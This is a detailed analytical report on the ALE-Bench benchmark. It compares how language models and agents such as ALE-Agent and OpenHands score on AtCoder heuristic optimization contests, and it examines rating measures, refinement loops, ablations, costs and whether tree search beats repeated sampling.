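Imajuku and colleagues examined this gap by comparing o4-mini-high with people whose ratings are between 2,050 and 2,150.

| Share of results at or above | o4-mini-high | People rated 2,050–2,150 |
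|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 1,600 | 32.5% | 56.2% |

The model reached a performance of 2,400 on two of the 40 problems, slightly more often than people with the same rating do. But it reached 1,600 on only 13 problems (32.5%), while a person with the same rating would have been expected to do so on 22 or 23. In consistency, o4-mini-high resembled people rated between 1,600 and 1,700, more than 400 points below it, who reach 1,600 in 33.9% of contests.

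Imajuku and colleagues conclude that the rating tends to overstate what AI systems can do. The comparison supports this, and the number of contests probably adds to the overstatement, since o4-mini-high has 40 results while someone in the human group may have as few as five. They don't separate the effect of having more results from that of the model's unevenness, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap.

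The ten-problem lite version shows how unstable the rating can be. Imajuku and colleagues recalculated o4-mini-high's results from the full test using only those ten problems. Its average performance fell by 109 points, to 1,411, while its rating fell by 718 points, to 1,386. The programs were the same, but the lite rating was based on ten results instead of 40, and none of the ten reached 2,000.

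An AI system's percentile can also be worse by rating than by average performance. On the lite version, o4-mini-high is in the top 31.2% by average performance but only the top 48.2% by rating. The gap is smaller for ALE-Agent, which is in the top 6.8% by average performance and the top 8.6% by rating on the lite version. Anyone who compares two percentiles needs to know which measure each one uses and how many problems the agent attempted.

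The average performance percentile also has a weakness, which Imajuku and colleagues don't discuss. For most of the period the benchmark covers, a poor result could not lower a person's rating, and AtCoder told contestants so. Some of them probably entered contests casually, submitted a simple program after an hour and then stopped. Such entries have little or no effect on a person's rating but lower their average performance. An agent works on every problem until it finishes or its time runs out. If it were compared only with people who tried their hardest throughout, its average performance percentile might be lower than the benchmark suggests. There is no estimate of how common casual entries are, so the size of this effect is unknown.

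### What happens beyond first place

A rank shows how many people did better than the agent, but not by how much. On the food delivery problem, suppose the best human scored 1,700,000. One agent scores 1,700,100, with a route of about 4,882 units on each map. Another scores 1,818,200, with routes of 4,500 units. The second agent's routes are about 8% shorter, which would matter to a delivery company, but each agent ranks first against the human contestants and receives the same performance value.

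The opposite happens where human scores are close together. An agent can gain dozens of places there by improving its score by a fraction of a percent. As in the Hash Code data, a rank depends on the distribution of human scores as much as on the quality of the program.

The limit at first place is more serious for a benchmark meant to last. Because ALE-Bench takes its performance values from the human results, no agent can receive a higher value on a problem than the human winner did. An agent that beat every contestant on all 40 problems would average the same performance as the 40 winners. A second agent with much better solutions to every problem would get the same average, rating and percentile as the first.

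The measure would become less useful well before that point. If two agents both take first place on the same 30 problems, their averages can differ only because of the other ten, even if one agent is clearly better on the 30. As agents improve, fewer problems help to tell them apart. An AI agent has already won a live contest, AHC058, so first place on an individual problem is within reach.

Imajuku and colleagues argue that the benchmark will remain meaningful after AI systems surpass the best human experts, because scores can keep rising. Their argument holds for the problems but not for the measures they recommend. They acknowledge in an appendix that comparing agents by raw score requires a separate leaderboard, which users could build but is "not a built-in feature".

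The benchmark records the agent's score on every hidden case, so the data for such a leaderboard exist. On a single problem, ranking agents by total score is easy if the total is a plain sum, but takes more work if the scores are rescaled. Two agents that beat every human on every case of AHC016 would each get the maximum share of 1 on every case, and so the same total. Under the AHC025 rule, both would place first on every case. Separating them requires comparing their original scores case by case.

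Combining different problems is harder still, because there is no natural way to convert points for shorter routes into points for tighter packing. One option is to extend the AHC016 rule and divide each agent's score by the best score that any human or agent has achieved. In the food delivery example, the agent with 1,700,100 points would get 0.935 and the agent with 1,818,200 would get 1. This would preserve the size of the lead, but a new record would lower everyone else's values, so results published at different times would have to be recalculated before they could be compared. A 1% gap could also be trivial in a contest where simple improvements are still available, but very large in one where the best programs are already close to the unknown optimum.

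Another option is to rank the agents against each other and calculate performance values from those ranks. This would restore a common scale, and a new agent could rise above the old first place. But an agent's performance value would depend on which other agents took part, and it could no longer be converted to a percentile among human contestants.

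## Tests of models without a specialized agent

When ALE-Bench came out, AI models still scored far below first place. In spring 2025, Imajuku and colleagues ran two controlled experiments on general-purpose models. In one, a model wrote a single valid program for each problem. In the other, it kept rewriting its program for up to four hours. The models got plain instructions and test results, without the expert hints and tree search of ALE-Agent. Sakana AI's leaderboard now covers newer models under a different procedure, but the two experiments still show how much of a result comes from the procedure, because four models went through both on the same 40 problems.

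### One valid program per problem

The one-shot test covered 22 models: nine from OpenAI, seven from Google, four from Anthropic and two from DeepSeek. Eight were reasoning models, which produce long intermediate working before they answer. The "high" in names such as o3-high means the model was set to do more of this working.

The prompt described each model as a world-class algorithm engineer in a programming contest, with instructions to analyze the problem, think about which algorithms might earn a high rank, and write a complete program. The framework then ran the program on the 50 public cases. If every output was valid, the program went on to the private evaluation. If not, the model received the error and tried again, up to five programs in all. The fifth program went on to the private evaluation even if it failed.

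The researchers allowed the extra tries so that a good idea wouldn't fail because of a slip in the output format or a program that ran slightly too long. But a model could not improve a program that already worked. If its first food delivery program served the first 50 orders on the list one at a time, the route was valid on every map and the attempt ended. A one-shot result therefore reflects a model's first working program, which may be much worse than the best one it could have written.

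The table shows the results in C++ for eight of the models, including the six with the highest averages.

| Model | Average performance | Short contests | Long contests | Problems at 1,600 or above | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 1,044 | 1,116 | 946 | 2 | $0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 872 | 905 | 827 | 2 | $0.19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 860 | 911 | 792 | 1 | $0.38 |
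| o4-mini-high | 841 | 866 | 808 | 0 | $0.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 833 | 851 | 810 | 0 | $0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 938 | 688 | 2 | $0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 779 | 755 | 0 | $0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 760 | 713 | 822 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Average human | 1,260 | 1,252 | 1,257 | 9 or 10 | – |

OpenAI's o3-high was the only model to average more than 1,000, but it finished 216 points below the average human. In other results on the benchmark, averages of 1,016 and 1,167 were in the top 73.4% and 56.9% of regular contestants, so o3-high ranked between those two levels, in the lower half. Its rating put it in the top 43.2%, but ratings tend to overstate these models' ability.

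The 22 models wrote programs for 40 problems in three languages, for a total of 2,640 programs. None reached a performance of 2,000, and only 20 reached 1,600, a level the average human reaches in nearly a quarter of contests.

In C++, the eight reasoning models averaged 834 and the other 14 averaged 573. This comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning because the second group includes several older and smaller models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a fairer comparison because the researchers ran it with its reasoning mode on and off. Turning reasoning on added only 27 points in C++, but an average of 98 points across the three languages.

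The choice of programming language made a modest difference to the models' average performance, which was 668 in C++, 624 in Python and 611 in Rust. The later conference poster by Imajuku and colleagues ranks Rust ahead of Python, which matches the order by rating but not by average performance. Only one of the 880 Python programs reached 1,600, compared with nine in C++ and ten in Rust. The likely reason is that Python code often runs tens of times slower than C++, so an annealing program in Python can try far fewer changes before the time limit. Most one-shot programs were too simple for speed to matter much, which would explain why the averages are so close. o3-high did slightly better in Python (1,066) and Rust (1,063) than in C++.

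### How the refinement loop works

The second experiment tested GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all writing in C++. It did not include o3-high, perhaps because 150 responses on each of the 40 problems, at $0.51 per response, would have cost about $3,000.

The first request was the same as in the one-shot test. After that, the framework tested each new program on the 50 public cases and sent the model a request with these parts:

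1. the problem statement and limits
2. the model's own summary of its earlier attempts
3. the best program so far, with its total score and its score on each case
4. the latest program and its results, if it was not also the best
5. an instruction to analyze the results, write a new summary and improve the program

The improvement could range from a small bug fix to a new algorithm. The cycle repeated for four hours, or for three and a half on the one shorter contest. Unlike in the one-shot test, the attempt continued after the model produced a valid program.

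Suppose the best program so far for the food delivery problem is a greedy one that scores a total of 625,000 on the 50 maps. The model adds simulated annealing over the sequence of stops, which raises the total to 780,000, and the new program becomes the best. In the next round, the model adds a move that replaces one of the chosen food orders with another, but a bug makes the courier reach a customer before the restaurant on some maps. The next request contains the faulty program with its error and the working program with its scores, so the model can either fix the bug or return to the earlier version.

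The summary was necessary because a model has no memory between requests, so each request must include any earlier work the model needs. In the one-shot test, the researchers sent the whole conversation each time, which is practical for five programs. Over four hours, however, a model may write about 100. With a full history, the hundredth request would contain the previous 99 programs and their results, which is more text than a model can take in at once. The 100 requests together would contain 4,950 copies of old programs, compared with about 200 if each request included only the best and the latest program. Because model providers charge by the length of the text, sending the full history would also have cost far too much.

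Because the loop keeps so little, it can lose a different approach that scores slightly worse at first. The code for that approach stays available only while the model keeps working on it. Once the model returns to the best program, all that remains of the other one is whatever the summary includes about it. This makes the loop rather like hill climbing, with whole programs in place of routes, and it can get stuck in the same way.

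When time ran out, the framework submitted the program with the best total on the public cases. This rule is sensible if the contest adds up raw scores. On problems with rescaled scores, such as AHC016 and AHC025, the program with the best raw total would not always rank highest. The model could not have corrected for this exactly, because the rescaling depends on human scores that it may not see.

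### What four hours gained

Every model improved by more than 440 points.

| Model | One-shot | After refinement | Gain | Percentile after refinement | Cost per problem, one-shot | Cost per problem, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 1,520 | 679 | Top 22.3% | $0.04 | $7.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1,352 | 520 | Top 36.8% | $0.47 | $11.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 760 | 1,220 | 460 | Top 51.1% | $0.06 | $1.14 |
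| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1,217 | 448 | Top 51.5% | $0.01 | $2.14 |

In these tests, the procedure mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, reached 1,217 after refinement, while the best one-shot C++ result among the 22 models was 1,044. One-shot results were also poor predictors of how models would compare after refinement. o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nine points apart in the one-shot test and 168 apart after refinement. The three-point difference between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini doesn't show which is better, since the researchers ran each model only once.

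Refinement cost between 18 and about 240 times as much as a one-shot attempt, but the totals were small. All 40 problems together cost about $46 for DeepSeek-R1 and $445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, not counting the computers that ran the tests. Dividing the cost per problem by the cost per response suggests that DeepSeek-R1 answered roughly 50 times per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro 80 times, o4-mini-high 150 times and GPT-4.1 mini over 200 times. Some models therefore made several times as many attempts as others in the same four hours. DeepSeek-R1 improved slightly more than GPT-4.1 mini with about a quarter as many responses, so the number of attempts alone does not explain the gains.

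Picking the best of many attempts may explain a good part of the gains from refinement. A model that writes 150 programs and submits the best will do better than one that submits its first, even if it learns nothing from the scores. Suppose the scores of independent one-shot programs by o4-mini-high followed a bell curve with its average of 841 and a standard deviation of 250. The best of 150 would then average about 1,500, almost the same as the model's result after refinement. The standard deviation is invented, and the real spread could be much smaller. Even so, a higher score after four hours is not enough to establish that a model built on its earlier work.

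To find out, one would have to compare refinement with an equal number of independent attempts. The poster lists the question as "Long-Horizon Reasoning vs. Brute-force Exploration" and favours long-horizon reasoning, but gives no figures. An unsigned online summary of the conference paper by Imajuku and colleagues describes a suitable control, in which the best of 150 independent one-shot runs scored below refinement. The summary doesn't give the size of the gap and mislabels some of the benchmark's other results, so it is only weak support.

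Records of individual runs give direct evidence of cumulative work. On AHC041, a four-hour contest, o4-mini-high's public score rose steadily, with large gains even in the middle of the run, and its program grew longer. Imajuku and colleagues compare this to the way people build a solution in stages. Independent attempts would not normally produce a program that keeps growing, so the model's final performance of 2,306, one of its best results, seems to have come from refinement.

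### Why simulated annealing suited the models

o4-mini-high reached a performance of 2,000 on six problems: AHC005, AHC006, AHC012, AHC020, AHC041 and AHC044. All six came from short contests, and all six suit simulated annealing. The other models' best results were mostly on problems of the same kind. Sakana AI likewise describes current AI as very good at this method.

The three reasoning models all did extremely well on AHC006, the food delivery problem. o4-mini-high got 2,472, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2,456 and DeepSeek-R1 2,440, while GPT-4.1 mini got only 1,322. The contest dates from 2021 and people have published solutions since, so the models may have benefited from seeing them in training. But the problem would suit the refinement loop in any case, because a model can improve an annealing program one part at a time. The standard parts are a way to represent the route, a set of neighbour moves,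 a fast way to compute the change in length, and a temperature schedule. Once these work together, the model can replace one part in each round and see from the total score whether the change helped.

Problems that depend on an unusual insight offer no such path. If every small change to a program leaves the score about the same, the model can't use the scores to choose which new idea to try. The results on two long contests fit this pattern. On AHC025, the four models' performances were 1,209, 1,210, 1,210 and 1,216. On AHC033, a planning problem, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini-high both got 959, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 971. Such similar results from very different models suggest that they all settled on much the same simple method, though the researchers do not report comparing the programs.

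DeepSeek-R1 scored 2,348 on AHC035, which is the most interesting exception to the annealing pattern. The next best model scored 1,638. Contestants in AHC035 breed plants to get a seed with the highest possible total value across several criteria. They plant seeds on a grid, and two neighbours produce a new seed that takes its value on each criterion from one parent or the other.

A seed's total value is a misleading guide for breeding, because a seed that is fairly good on every criterion can have a high total but no top values to pass on. It is more important to find the highest available value on each criterion and keep all of these through breeding. DeepSeek-R1's program first picked the seeds that had many of the top values, then arranged them so that neighbours together had the top values on as many criteria as possible. For example, if one seed has the top value on criteria 1, 2 and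 4 and its neighbour has it on 2 and 3, their offspring could have the top values on all four.

Imajuku and colleagues call this a reasonable baseline. Many higher-ranked humans improved on the same idea, for instance by using simulated annealing to decide where each seed should go, or a scoring function that also gave credit for values just below the top. DeepSeek-R1 had none of these refinements. It ranked high because its plain greedy method measured the right thing, which shows that at least one of the models could occasionally do well without a standard technique to tune.

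The same model could be excellent on one problem and poor on the next, as these five short contests show.

| Problem | GPT-4.1 mini | o4-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC006 | 1,322 | 2,472 | 2,456 | 2,440 |
| AHC009 | 1,077 | 791 | 2,446 | 841 |
| AHC012 | 977 | 2,236 | 123 | 674 |
| AHC020 | 1,395 | 2,545 | −70 | 1,726 |
| AHC035 | 1,257 | 1,638 | 1,592 | 2,348 |

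o4-mini-high had the best average, but its 791 on AHC009 was the worst of the four, on a problem where Gemini 2.5 Pro got 2,446. Someone who could pick the right model for each problem would do much better than any single model did.

### Programs that scored zero, and a missing summary

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two lowest results in the table, 123 on AHC012 and −70 on AHC020, were mostly due to the time limit rather than weak algorithms. The model sometimes wrote programs that ran for 1.98 seconds when the limit was 2. These programs passed all 50 public cases, but running time varies slightly between runs, so they exceeded the limit on a few hidden cases. A single failure sets the total to zero.

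A program with a 1% chance of exceeding the time limit on any one case will pass all 50 public cases about 61% of the time, but all 150 hidden cases only about 22% of the time. The refinement loop may encourage programs to run close to the limit, since a longer search tends to score slightly higher on the public cases and the loop keeps the highest-scoring program. The extra time adds little, since stopping at 1.9 seconds instead of 1.98 gives up only 4% of the search.

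Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1,352 on all 40 problems and about 1,422 without the two it failed, so the failures lowered its average by about 70 points. Imajuku and colleagues let the results stand because AtCoder's contestants face the same risk and experienced ones avoid it. That reasoning is only partly fair, because the model had no warning of the failures. Both problems came from short contests, where a human contestant would have seen the failure on the deciding cases within minutes and could have resubmitted a safer version.

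On some problems, DeepSeek-R1 often failed to follow the instruction to write a summary. The next request then included a notice that the summary was missing, but the framework had deleted the earlier conversation, so the model had no record of what it had already tried. It still had its best and latest programs, but it made little progress in the four hours. After analyzing the logs, the researchers attributed its only performance below 400, a 383 on AHC001, to this problem. A scaffold that wrote the summaries itself, or repeated the request until the model supplied one, would probably have prevented much of it. GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini-high had no result below 400.

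### Short contests, long contests and the four-hour limit

Imajuku and colleagues conclude that AI systems still fall well short of human experts at solving problems over a long period. Much of their evidence is the gap in performance between the two contest formats, which the one-shot results help explain.

| Model | Short contests, one-shot | Short contests, refined | Long contests, one-shot | Long contests, refined |
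|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 779 | 1,293 | 755 | 1,114 |
| o4-mini-high | 866 | 1,677 | 808 | 1,307 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 938 | 1,389 | 688 | 1,301 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 713 | 1,268 | 822 | 1,155 |

In the one-shot test, the 22 models scored about the same on short and long contests in C++, averaging 664 and 672. After four hours of refinement, all four models tested scored higher on short contests than on long ones, with o4-mini-high scoring 370 points higher. It reached 1,600 on 12 of the 23 short contests but on only one of the 17 long ones, where it scored 1,602. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap was just 88 points, partly because its two zero scores were both on short contests. Without them, its short-contest average would be about 1,519 and the gap 218.

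The models gained more from refinement on short contests, for at least three possible reasons. First, people in a long contest discover sophisticated methods over many days, and the models may not be able to match these however long they work. Second, a standard method such as simulated annealing, which the models handle well, more often works in short contests. Third, the models had only four hours, which is the whole of a typical short contest but 2% of a 199-hour contest and about 1% of a 367-hour one.

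The time difference is smaller in practice than these percentages suggest, because people sleep, work and take days off during a two-week contest. Someone who spends three hours a day on it for ten days puts in 30 hours. That is still more than seven times as long as the models had, and the person's ideas can also develop away from the screen. In short contests, both sides have four hours, but the models test far more programs in that time. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that this may be how the models outperform humans there.

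In long contests, o4-mini-high had a performance of 1,307 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,301, compared with 1,257 for the average human. Each model therefore did slightly better in four hours than the average regular contestant does in one to two weeks.

The benefit of more time depends on whether the models were still improving when they stopped. On AHC045, which gave human contestants 240 hours, o4-mini-high's public score hardly rose during the four hours. If the model could no longer find useful changes, another 236 hours of the same loop might have added little, and the limit was the model or the loop around it. This is the best evidence for the paper's conclusion, but it comes from one problem. The paper shows only a few such curves and does not say on how many of the 17 long contests the score had levelled off. A flat curve can also be misleading, since a run may stall for hours before a better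 solution raises the score.

The loop may also partly explain any failure to make progress over a long period, because it discarded most of the models' earlier work. It left them one summary and at most two programs, whereas a person in a two-week contest can keep notes, old versions and half-finished experiments.

Longer runs would be the obvious way to separate these explanations, and they were feasible. The 17 long contests lasted 4,160 hours in total. At its spending rate in the four-hour test, o4-mini-high would have cost about $7,500 to run for all of those hours. With enough machines to run the contests in parallel, this would have taken a little over 15 days, the length of the longest one. A cheaper check would be to rank each four-hour program against the scores people had reached after a similar amount of work. This would require AtCoder's confidential minute-by-minute leaderboards,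 and even those show only when people submitted, not how many hours they had worked.

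## ALE-Agent and the comparison of agent designs

The plain refinement loop kept only its best program, its latest program and a summary, so it easily lost ideas that scored slightly worse at first. Sakana AI designed ALE-Agent to keep many programs and to develop a good one in many directions at once. In the 2025 tests, ALE-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average performance of 1,879 on the ten lite problems, compared with 1,198 for the same model in the plain loop, but it cost about nine times as much. Imajuku and colleagues ran simpler versions of the agent to find out which parts of the design mattered, but those versions also wrote far fewer programs.

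### How ALE-Agent searches

ALE-Agent arranges its programs in a tree, in which the revised versions of a program are its children. The search runs like this:

1. The model reads the problem statement and writes a first set of programs. It gets no starting code from a human.
2. The agent runs each program on 50 local cases and ranks it. The ranking favours programs that produce valid output on more of the cases and, among valid programs, those with better scores.
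3. The agent takes the highest-ranked program that it has not yet expanded and sends the model 30 requests at once, each asking for an improved version.
4. In each of the 30 conversations, the model first plans an improvement and then writes code over three turns, which gives it two chances to correct itself. The best of the three versions becomes a child.
5. The agent adds the children to the ranking, rules out the parent for further expansion, and goes back to step 3 until the four hours are over.

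This is a best-first search. The usual form adds one new program at a time, but ALE-Agent adds 30, both for variety and to save time. A reasoning model can take several minutes to answer, so an agent that sends one request at a time spends most of its session waiting.

Each request contains the parent program with its results on every case, the best program found so far with its results, and a hint about what to improve. The general design also includes a summary of recent attempts, as in the plain loop. Imajuku and colleagues left it out of the version with 30 children because a shared history might have led the 30 conversations towards the same ideas.

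Suppose one of the first programs for the food delivery problem uses simulated annealing and totals 780,000 on the 50 maps. Another uses beam search and totals 760,000, and the rest are greedy programs at about 625,000. The agent expands the annealing program. If a dozen of its children score between 781,000 and 800,000, they all rank above the beam search program, and the agent expands every one of them before it returns to beam search. The beam search program stays in the tree, but the agent may run out of time before developing it.

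The agent has time for only a few expansions. At $100.33 per problem and $0.113 per response, it received about 890 responses. If each child took three or four responses, the agent produced roughly 220 to 300 children in seven to ten expansions. The testing time suggests a similar number, since one expansion produces up to 90 programs (30 children with three versions each), which take 15 minutes to test at about 10 seconds per program. The tree was therefore broad but shallow, and its variety probably came more from the 30 attempts at each step than from returning to older branches.

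### The four hints

The hints are what Imajuku and colleagues call domain knowledge. The agent picks from four prompts at random:

- **Speed.** The model looks for the slowest parts of the program and considers both small optimizations and completely different approaches.
- **Annealing state.** If the program uses simulated annealing, the model considers whether the way it represents a solution limits the search.
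- **Annealing neighbours.** The model considers better neighbour moves. The prompt mentions the balance between small and large moves, whether the moves can reach every valid solution, and how to keep solutions valid along the way.
- **Beam search.** The model considers adding or improving a beam search, with attention to the beam width, the scoring of partial solutions, and the balance between quality and diversity.

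All four hints tell the model to think broadly and not to write code yet. For the food delivery problem, the third could lead it to the move that replaces one chosen order with another, but the prompt doesn't mention this move or anything else specific to one problem. An experienced contestant would find all four obvious.

The hints are also narrow. Two of the four concern simulated annealing and one concerns beam search, so on a problem that needs neither method, only the general hint about speed is relevant.

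Hints can still make a large difference to a search. Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. They used ShinkaEvolve, a system that repeatedly asks models to revise programs from an archive. It found the best previously reported packing in all three runs with its usual expert prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge. Three runs per prompt is a very small sample, but the difference shows why agents being compared should get the same hints.

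### What each part added

Imajuku and colleagues tested the parts of ALE-Agent in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much worse it performs. All three versions used Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote C++ and had up to four hours per problem. The base version had no hints and followed a single path, with one child per parent. The second added the hints, and the third added the tree search. The number of responses in the table is the cost per problem divided by the cost per response.

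| Version | Average performance | Percentile | Short contests | Long contests | Cost per problem | Responses per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,167 | Top 56.9% | 1,121 | 1,213 | $7.64 | 67 |
| With hints | 1,264 | Top 46.7% | 1,448 | 1,079 | $11.12 | 82 |
| With hints and tree search | 1,879 | Top 6.8% | 2,285 | 1,474 | $100.33 | 888 |

The 97-point gain in the second row is weak evidence for the value of the hints, because the second version also gave the model extra turns. The base version accepted a new program as soon as it passed all the local cases, whereas the second version let the model revise its program over three turns and kept the best. The gain may also be partly luck, since performance rose on six problems and fell on four, and the average on long contests dropped by 134 points.

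Comparing the base version with the plain refinement loop suggests how much luck can matter. The two work in almost the same way, and with the same model they had similar averages of 1,167 and 1,198. On single problems, though, their scores often differed widely. On AHC026, the base version got 712 and the plain loop got 1,313. On AHC039, the base version got 1,661, while the plain loop's average implies a result of about 820. If procedures this similar can differ by 600 or 800 points on one problem, a single run on ten problems cannot establish a gain of 97.

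The gain from the third version is much more convincing. It averaged 616 points more than the second and did better on all ten problems. It is less clear whether the tree or the additional programs caused the improvement.

The ablation also has no version with tree search but without hints. Imajuku and colleagues tried that combination only in a live contest, under different conditions. The results therefore don't show whether tree search would have done as well without the hints.

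### Results on individual problems

The average of 1,879 covers two very different sets of results.

| Problem | Format | Base | With hints | With hints and tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC039 | Short | 1,661 | 2,039 | 2,880 |
| AHC015 | Short | 1,265 | 1,315 | 2,446 |
| AHC046 | Short | 725 | 737 | 2,153 |
| AHC024 | Short | 1,243 | 1,830 | 1,980 |
| AHC026 | Short | 712 | 1,320 | 1,965 |
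| AHC027 | Long | 1,168 | 719 | 1,740 |
| AHC011 | Long | 1,447 | 1,531 | 1,652 |
| AHC016 | Long | 1,262 | 1,199 | 1,457 |
| AHC025 | Long | 1,113 | 886 | 1,331 |
| AHC008 | Long | 1,075 | 1,061 | 1,189 |

The full agent performed better on short contests, where it averaged 2,285, than on long ones, where it averaged 1,474. Its worst short-contest result was better than its best long-contest result, and all three of its results of 2,000 or more came from short contests. Its overall average of 1,879 describes neither group well, so any prediction of how it would do in the next AHC should take the contest's length into account.

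ALE-Agent's result on AHC039, a partitioning problem, corresponds to fifth place. Its program uses simulated annealing, and AtCoder's own judge gave it a matching score when Imajuku and colleagues resubmitted it. No other system in the 2025 tests reached 2,800 on any problem. ALE-Agent's average on the other nine problems is 1,768. *KAPSO* (2026), a paper on a rival agent, also cites the AHC039 result as a high score that ALE-Agent did not consistently match in other short contests.

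On AHC008 the full agent got 1,189, which is below the average human's 1,257 in long contests. Plain refinement with the same model had reached 1,182, and o4-mini-high had reached 1,217 for about $7. On AHC025, where all four models in the refinement test had stopped near 1,210, ALE-Agent got 1,331, so it did move past that point, though not far. (Because the lite version uses fewer hidden cases in long contests, small differences from the refinement test mean little.)

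The short time limit probably explains some of the gap between the formats. ALE-Agent, too, had only four hours for long contests, and seven to ten expansions leave little room to develop a solution that needs many stages. The hints may also favour short contests, where standard annealing works more often.

The mix of formats also affects the agent's overall average. Half of the lite problems come from short contests, compared with 57.5% of the full set. If the agent kept the same average for each format, its overall average on the full set would be about 1,940. It could be higher still, because the lite problems are harder than average, but Imajuku and colleagues did not run ALE-Agent on all 40 problems.

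### A general-purpose agent that stopped early

The ablation compares ALE-Agent only with simpler versions of itself. Imajuku and colleagues also tested OpenHands, an agent for general software work, which can edit files, run commands and use a web browser. They gave it the problem statement, commands for compiling a program, and access to the visualizer through a local web page, which made it the only system in their tests that could look at pictures of its solutions.

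OpenHands attempted all 40 problems with three models. In the table, the one-shot and refinement results are the C++ results on the same problems.

| Model | One-shot | OpenHands | Refinement | Cost per problem, OpenHands | Cost per problem, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 625 | 1,217 | $0.11 | $2.14 |
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 918 | 1,520 | $2.32 | $7.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 909 | 1,352 | $3.33 | $11.13 |

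OpenHands did slightly better than a single valid program with two of the models and worse with GPT-4.1 mini. The conference poster by Imajuku and colleagues compares three agents that use Gemini 2.5 Pro on the lite problems. OpenHands averaged 903, plain refinement 1,198 and ALE-Agent 1,879.

The main reason seems to be that OpenHands often quit long before the time was up. Running 40 problems four at a time, for four hours each, would take about 40 hours, but the whole test finished within a day, so the average session lasted less than two and a half hours. The instructions may have encouraged this. The first message told the agent to keep improving its program even after it produced valid output, but the message with each set of test results also told it to finish if it thought it had done its best.

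Stopping early is a weakness in an agent for these contests, because a better score is almost always possible. A few lines of code could fix this by restarting the agent until the four hours were over, but nobody knows how OpenHands would have scored then. The comparison shows that an unmodified general-purpose agent did not work persistently on these problems. It provides little evidence on whether browsing, file editing and the visualizer are useful for algorithm design.

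### Better search or more attempts

The full ALE-Agent cost nine times as much per problem as the version without tree search and received almost 11 times as many responses. Imajuku and colleagues say it wrote about 1,000 programs per problem. As in the plain loop, much of the gain could come from picking the best of so many programs.

The published results allow a rough estimate of the gain from spending the same money on nine separate runs of the single-path version with hints, then submitting the best program from any of them. The gain depends on how much results vary between runs. Imajuku and colleagues ran each version only once, but the base version and the plain refinement loop are similar enough to treat as two runs of the same version. They differ by 264 points per problem on average. If results follow a bell curve, this implies a standard deviation of about 234 points, and the best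 of nine runs would average about 350 points more than a single run.

By this estimate, picking the best of nine runs would account for more than half of the 616-point gain. The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten problems and because differences between the two procedures make the spread look larger than it is. The remaining 270 points or so could come from the tree, which puts more effort into the paths that are going well, or from error in the estimate.

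This calculation leaves out the benefit of working in parallel. A single path has to wait for each response before it sends the next request, so at $11.12 per four-hour session, it would need 36 hours to spend $100. ALE-Agent sends 30 requests at once, so it can use a larger budget to generate more programs before the deadline. Separate runs in parallel would have the same advantage without a tree search.

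Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler search methods that used models from the same family. They tested them on the same ten lite problems and allowed each method 50 programs per problem. In the first simple method, the model wrote every program from scratch. In the second, it wrote ten programs at a time, and each new group started from a random selection of the earlier programs that had run successfully. Neither method deliberately favoured high-scoring programs until the final choice. Each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems.

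This casts doubt on the assumption that a more elaborate search is better. But Gideoni and colleagues did not test ALE-Agent, and they reported scores on the public cases. Their 50 programs were also only a twentieth of the number ALE-Agent wrote, and a search that builds on earlier programs may need longer to produce better results.

Some evidence for that comes from Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They compared three evolutionary methods, which repeatedly revise good programs, with independent sampling, which starts from scratch each time. Tokens are the small units of text by which providers measure and charge for a model's work. When both approaches had used the same number of tokens, the evolutionary methods scored higher by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on a geometry problem about spreading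 points apart, the difference was 23% to 28%. By the end, independent sampling had almost stopped improving, while the evolutionary methods were still getting better.

None of these tasks came from AtCoder. In AtCoder contests where many contestants have similar scores, a program that scores 5% more may rank far higher, so a method with a modest lead in raw score could have a large lead in performance.

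Oved and colleagues also show why the number of programs is a poor measure of effort. In their tests, one evolutionary step cost about six times as much as one independent program, because the request had to include earlier code. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on ALE-Bench, independent programs seem to cost more. A response cost $0.242 in the one-shot test and $0.113 in ALE-Agent, perhaps because the model reasons longer when it starts from scratch. At those prices, $100 buys about 890 responses for ALE-Agent and about 410 for independent sampling.

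An equal-budget test of ALE-Agent would have to keep spending per problem the same for every agent, as well as the model, the basic prompts and the four-hour limit. Several alternative designs would be worth testing at about $100 per problem.

| Alternative | What a comparison with ALE-Agent would show |
|---|---|
| Nine parallel runs of the single-path version with hints | Whether sharing results between paths helps |
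| Independent programs written from the problem statement | Whether building on earlier programs helps |
| 30 revisions at a time, always of the best program so far | Whether returning to other branches helps |
| Tree search without hints | Whether the hints help |

The third alternative is close to hill sampling, a method described in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026). The model writes many edited versions of the best program so far, and the best version replaces that program if it scores at least as well. The process then repeats. It differs from ALE-Agent only when none of the 30 children beats its parent. Hill sampling then tries the same parent again, while ALE-Agent moves on to the next-best program. With the same number of responses, hill sampling did better than independent sampling on two mathematical problems and about equally well on a third.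 If it also matched ALE-Agent on contest problems, ALE-Agent's tree would be unnecessary.

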